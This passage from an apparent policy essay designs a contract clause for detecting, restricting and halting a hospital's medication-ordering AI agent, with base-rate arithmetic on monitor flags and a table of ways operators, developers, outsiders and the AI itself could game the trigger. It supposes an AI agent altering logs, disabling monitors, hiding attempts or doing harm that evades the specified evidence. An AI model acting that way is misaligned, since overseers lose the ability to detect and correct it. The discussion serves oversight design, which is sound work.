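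Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead the regulators in the meetings on 3 October. But Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The two are compatible because the charge concerned the written report, not the meetings. A contract could avoid the argument about intent by penalising the omission itself.

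The DMV's second ground is worth copying because it let the regulator halt the fleet over the missing information alone, without first settling how dangerous the cars were. Its weakness was that the suspension came 22 days after the crash, and for the first part of that time the DMV did not know what it had to judge.

### Penalties and silence

If catching an attempt leads to a harsh penalty, staff have a reason not to catch it. American aviation had this problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same high ground after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

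The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The next year NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. It removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the breach was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received well over a million reports, which shows that people will report under these terms, but not how many kept quiet before.

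A hospital can't fully copy this, because the agent must stop whether or not anyone is to blame. It can protect the pharmacist who reports the mismatch, and penalize only concealing evidence or missing a deadline. Leniency should also depend on reporting early. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for cooperation it offered after learning that the government was investigating. If a hospital can still get leniency at that stage, it has much less reason to report sooner.

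### How often a flag is real

Some acts, such as using a password that nobody gave the agent, are too rare to count, so a monitoring program has to flag each one. Suppose the medication agent takes a million actions a year and the monitor wrongly flags one in every 100,000, or ten a year. Suppose also that the agent makes one real attempt every five years, or 0.2 a year, and the monitor always flags it. A second check, using different evidence, then confirms 95% of the real flags and 1% of the false ones.

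| | Real flags per year | False flags per year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the monitor | 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 ÷ 10.2 = 2% |
| After the second check | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 | 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 | 0.19 ÷ 0.29 = 66% |

The monitor is very accurate, but 98% of its flags are false because real attempts are so rare. The hospital was willing to pay $8 million for a halt when the chance of a $50 million loss was at least 16%. After a first flag, that chance would be only about 2% even if every real attempt caused the loss. A confirmed flag justifies the halt if at least one in four real attempts would cause the loss.

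The hospital should therefore restrict the agent at the first flag and halt it once the second check confirms the flag. It would have a confirmed halt about every three and a half years, and a false one about every ten. The delay is tolerable only if the restricted agent can do little harm while the hospital waits for the second check. O'Brien and colleagues list several steps short of a shutdown, including limits on who may use a model, how often, for which tasks and with which features. For a medication agent, the obvious restriction is to let it draft orders but not send them.

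These results depend on the second check being independent. If it relies on the agent's own log, both checks may make the same mistake. If the second check confirmed 30% of false flags instead of 1%, only 6% of confirmed flags would be real. The calculations also assume that the monitor sees every attempt. If the agent hid half of them, about half of the confirmed flags would still be real, but one attempt every ten years would go unflagged, and a year without flags would be weak evidence that the agent was safe.

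### The harm done by stopping

An abrupt halt can injure someone. Perez compares an escalator, which people can usually stop safely, with a chemical plant, where cutting the power may release the heat and pressure that the running process controls. A medication agent falls between the two. If it has cancelled a patient's old blood thinner but not yet ordered the new one, an instant halt leaves the patient with neither.

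The hospital also has to choose where to stop the agent. Perez lists six places, including the model, the program that acts on its output, that program's access to other software, and the power supply. The developer controls the model, so the hospital may not be able to stop the agent there. Cutting the power may destroy the logs that investigators need. The hospital can, however, withdraw the agent's access to the ordering system, and this works whatever the model produces. Withdrawing access doesn't recall orders that the pharmacy has already received, so somebody must check the recent ones.

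A fallback needs people as well as software. Suppose each order takes the agent five actions, so a million actions a year produce 200,000 orders, or about 550 a day. If a pharmacist needs three minutes to approve each order, restricting the agent for a day adds about 27 hours of work, or four extra shifts. At $100 an hour, ten false flags a year, each leading to a one-day restriction, would cost about $28,000. That is far less than an $8 million halt, but the fallback works only if the hospital can find four pharmacists at short notice.

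*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that officials are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know the harm from it will be manageable. The paper is about catastrophes in which governments might shut down networks or power grids, but the point also applies to a hospital manager, who will find it easier to halt the agent if the night shift can cope without it.

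Gruetzemacher also separates accidents from cases in which a system works against its overseers. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers that reset quickly. In the second case, the halt should stay in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone, because restarting sooner would bring back the conditions that led to the halt. On the morning of the false log, the hospital doesn't know which case it has. It can risk a quick reset only if the second check dismisses the flag.

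### A clause for the medication agent

The clause below assumes the contract arrangement described earlier, in which an insurer bears $30 million of the possible loss and an escrow agent holds a deposit. The judge is a clinical-safety firm that works for a fixed fee. The insurer chooses the firm from a list that the hospital accepted before deployment.

1. Evidence. The restriction in paragraph 2 applies if, in any seven days and across all wards and copies, the agent logs seven or more safety checks of which the checking program has no record. It also applies if the monitor flags a single listed act: using a credential that nobody issued to the agent, altering a log, disabling a monitor, or placing an order after an instruction to stop. Neither harm nor intent is necessary. Work on a real patient's record counts even if the hospital calls it a test. If the hospital or the developer can't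 produce a record within four hours of a request, the judge must treat it as a flag.
2. Restriction. The ordering system must automatically and immediately stop accepting orders from the agent. The agent may still draft orders, and a pharmacist must approve each one.
3. Judge. The judge receives the records directly from the systems that make them. Within 24 hours it must confirm or dismiss the flag, using evidence other than the agent's own log and explanations.
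4. Halt. The hospital must halt every copy of the model that can affect orders within two hours if the judge confirms the flag or misses its deadline, or if the count in paragraph 1 reaches nine. Within that time, staff must complete or reverse any unfinished change to a patient's drugs. Pharmacists must then recheck every order that the agent has placed since the records last matched.
5. Fallback. The hospital must have enough pharmacists on call, and ordering software that doesn't use the same model, to handle a full day's orders. It must prove this every quarter in an unannounced eight-hour drill. If it fails, the agent stays restricted until the hospital passes.
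6. Records. The hospital and the developer must preserve all logs, instructions and details of the model version for two years. Neither may delete anything, change the model or cut the power to a machine until the judge has a copy. Copying must not delay the halt.
7. Restart. If the judge dismisses a flag, the restriction ends. After a halt, the agent may run again only when the judge certifies that somebody has reproduced the cause and removed it, and that the agent has since worked under restriction for 14 days without a new flag.
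8. Waiver and amendment. Any waiver or amendment needs the written consent of the hospital, the insurer and the licensing authority. A waiver covers one event and expires after 72 hours. It must state the evidence and the reason, and the authority must publish it within 30 days.
9. Penalty. If the hospital misses a deadline or conceals a record, the escrow agent pays $7 million of the hospital's deposit to the insurer once the judge certifies the breach. The hospital owes nothing merely because a flag occurred, and it may not punish staff who report one in good faith. The developer earns no fees while the agent is restricted or halted.

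The count runs over any seven days so that the hospital can't divide a cluster of entries between two calendar weeks. This raises the risk of a false alarm, because a year contains many more overlapping seven-day periods than calendar weeks. If harmless faults cause two entries a week at random, the chance of a halt at eight entries within a year is about 6% when counting by calendar week, but roughly 23% when counting over any seven days. Raising the limit to nine lowers the chance to about 7%. Similarly, a restriction at seven entries over any seven days is about as likely as one at six in a calendar week.

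The penalty is $7 million because the hospital that bears 40% of the loss and rereads the evidence as a 10% risk would halt only if the penalty exceeded $6 million, assuming certain enforcement. The deposit makes enforcement nearly certain, since the insurer doesn't have to sue. The waiver rule in paragraph 8 resembles the one in NHTSA's settlement with Cruise, which allows modification or waiver only in writing signed by all parties.

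### Attacks on the clause

| Who attacks | How | What the clause does | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Looks less | Treats a missing record as a flag | Acts that no record covers |
| Operator | Relabels the event | Restricts the agent before anyone explains | Persuading the judge within 24 hours |
| Operator | Splits the event | Counts all wards and copies over any seven days | Moving some work to a second agent under another contract |
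| Operator | Seeks a waiver | Requires three signatures and publication | All three may prefer to keep the ward open |
| Developer | Withholds records | Restricts the agent and stops the fees | Records that look complete but aren't |
| Regulator | Delays | Halts without the regulator | Informal pressure on the judge |
| Outsider | Plants evidence | Only restricts until the second check, if the count stays below nine | Nine forged log entries, or someone with access to both sets of records |
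| AI system | Avoids evidence | Uses records that the agent can't write to | Harm that leaves those records consistent |
| AI system | Causes false alarms | Keeps the cost of each flag low | Staff who come to ignore flags |

Relabelling is still the operator's best way to game the trigger. The clause leaves the dispute to a judge, who has one day to decide and will receive many innocent explanations from people who know the software better. The default in paragraph 4 helps, because the system halts if the judge is undecided. The automatic restriction also helps. People often fail to use a stop even when a rule requires it. Pilots, for example, abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, according to research that Perez cites. But a judge who wants to appear reasonable could dismiss nearly every flag and, with 98% of flags false, would nearly always be right. The licensing authority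 could test the judge by inserting a few invented flags with known answers each year.

The judge may also be too strict. The insurer chooses the firm that acts as judge and doesn't pay for the halt, so a firm that wants more work from the insurer has a reason to keep the agent off. The list the hospital accepted in advance reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. A court or a second firm could review a refusal to certify a restart, provided the agent stays off during the review.

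Losing its fees under this clause gives the developer a reason to produce the records quickly, but also a reason to avoid flags altogether, perhaps by training the model to write tidier logs. The hospital should keep its own copy of everything it sends to the model and receives back, so that the judge can compare it with the developer's records. The comparison would reveal a missing exchange, but not an undisclosed change to the model.

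An outsider who fakes a single listed act causes the pharmacists at most a day of extra work, unless the fake also fools the second check. Forged log entries can do more damage. Nine of them within seven days halt the agent under paragraph 4 whatever the judge finds, and the agent must then work under restriction for at least 14 days. If the judge finds that someone forged a log entry, the hospital should wait before restarting the agent, even though the agent did nothing wrong. Whoever forged the entry could probably have deleted one too, so the hospital can't rely on the log until it has found and closed the way in. The contract could also make the forger pay for the outage, but only if the forger is a party to it. The hospital depends on the criminal law to deter anyone else, much as London's transport authority relies on fines to discourage people from setting off its emergency systems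 without cause.

The hardest problem is a capable system that tries to avoid the trigger. Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls that the agent can't alter, disable or get around, and the clause follows that advice as far as it can. But every such rule relies on specified evidence, and a system can do harm that this evidence doesn't show. It could run every safety check and still recommend slightly poor treatment. It could also take one reasonable-looking step after another until it has gone well beyond its task. A hospital that relied on this clause alone would miss both, so it also needs people to review a random sample of the agent's orders on their medical merits.

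The hospital can also weaken the clause before signing it, by negotiating a short list of acts or a high limit. The text doesn't prevent this, so the licensing authority would have to set minimum requirements and revise the deposit when circumstances change. If the cost of a halt rose from $8 million to $16 million, the hospital would pay the $7 million instead of halting. The quarterly drills are meant to prevent that.

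### Copies of the same model

Paragraph 4 halts every copy of the model that can affect the hospital's orders. A manager could object that only one copy did anything wrong and the copies in other wards have clean records. The California DMV (2023) rejected a similar argument in a second order on 24 October 2023. It also suspended Cruise's permit to test driverless cars, although the car in the crash had been running under the commercial permit. It reasoned that the test cars might share the fault, and it kept them off the road until it could decide. The reasoning is even stronger for copies of one model, which differ only in their instructions and the data they receive.

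The same reasoning extends to every other hospital that uses the model, but acting on it there would cause much more disruption. Suppose 200 hospitals use the model, and each has one false confirmed flag every ten years. Together they would have 20 a year. If each flag halted the agent everywhere, every hospital would lose its agent about 20 times a year from false alarms alone.

Under a less disruptive rule, the judge would send the other hospitals a description of the evidence as soon as it confirmed a flag. Each hospital would have a day to search its records for the same pattern, and would restrict its agent if it found a match or couldn't finish in time. A match would establish that the cause was shared, which is enough reason to stop trusting the clean records elsewhere. It wouldn't prove deception, since an ordinary software fault would also appear in many places.

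If most of the hospitals then had to halt, their fallbacks could fail at the same time. Each may have passed its quarterly drill by calling the same agency for temporary pharmacists, and the agency can't staff 200 hospitals on the same morning. The licensing authority would need to compare the hospitals' fallback plans in advance. In an emergency, it could have every hospital restrict its agent immediately, then send the available pharmacists first to the hospitals with the strongest evidence against their agents.
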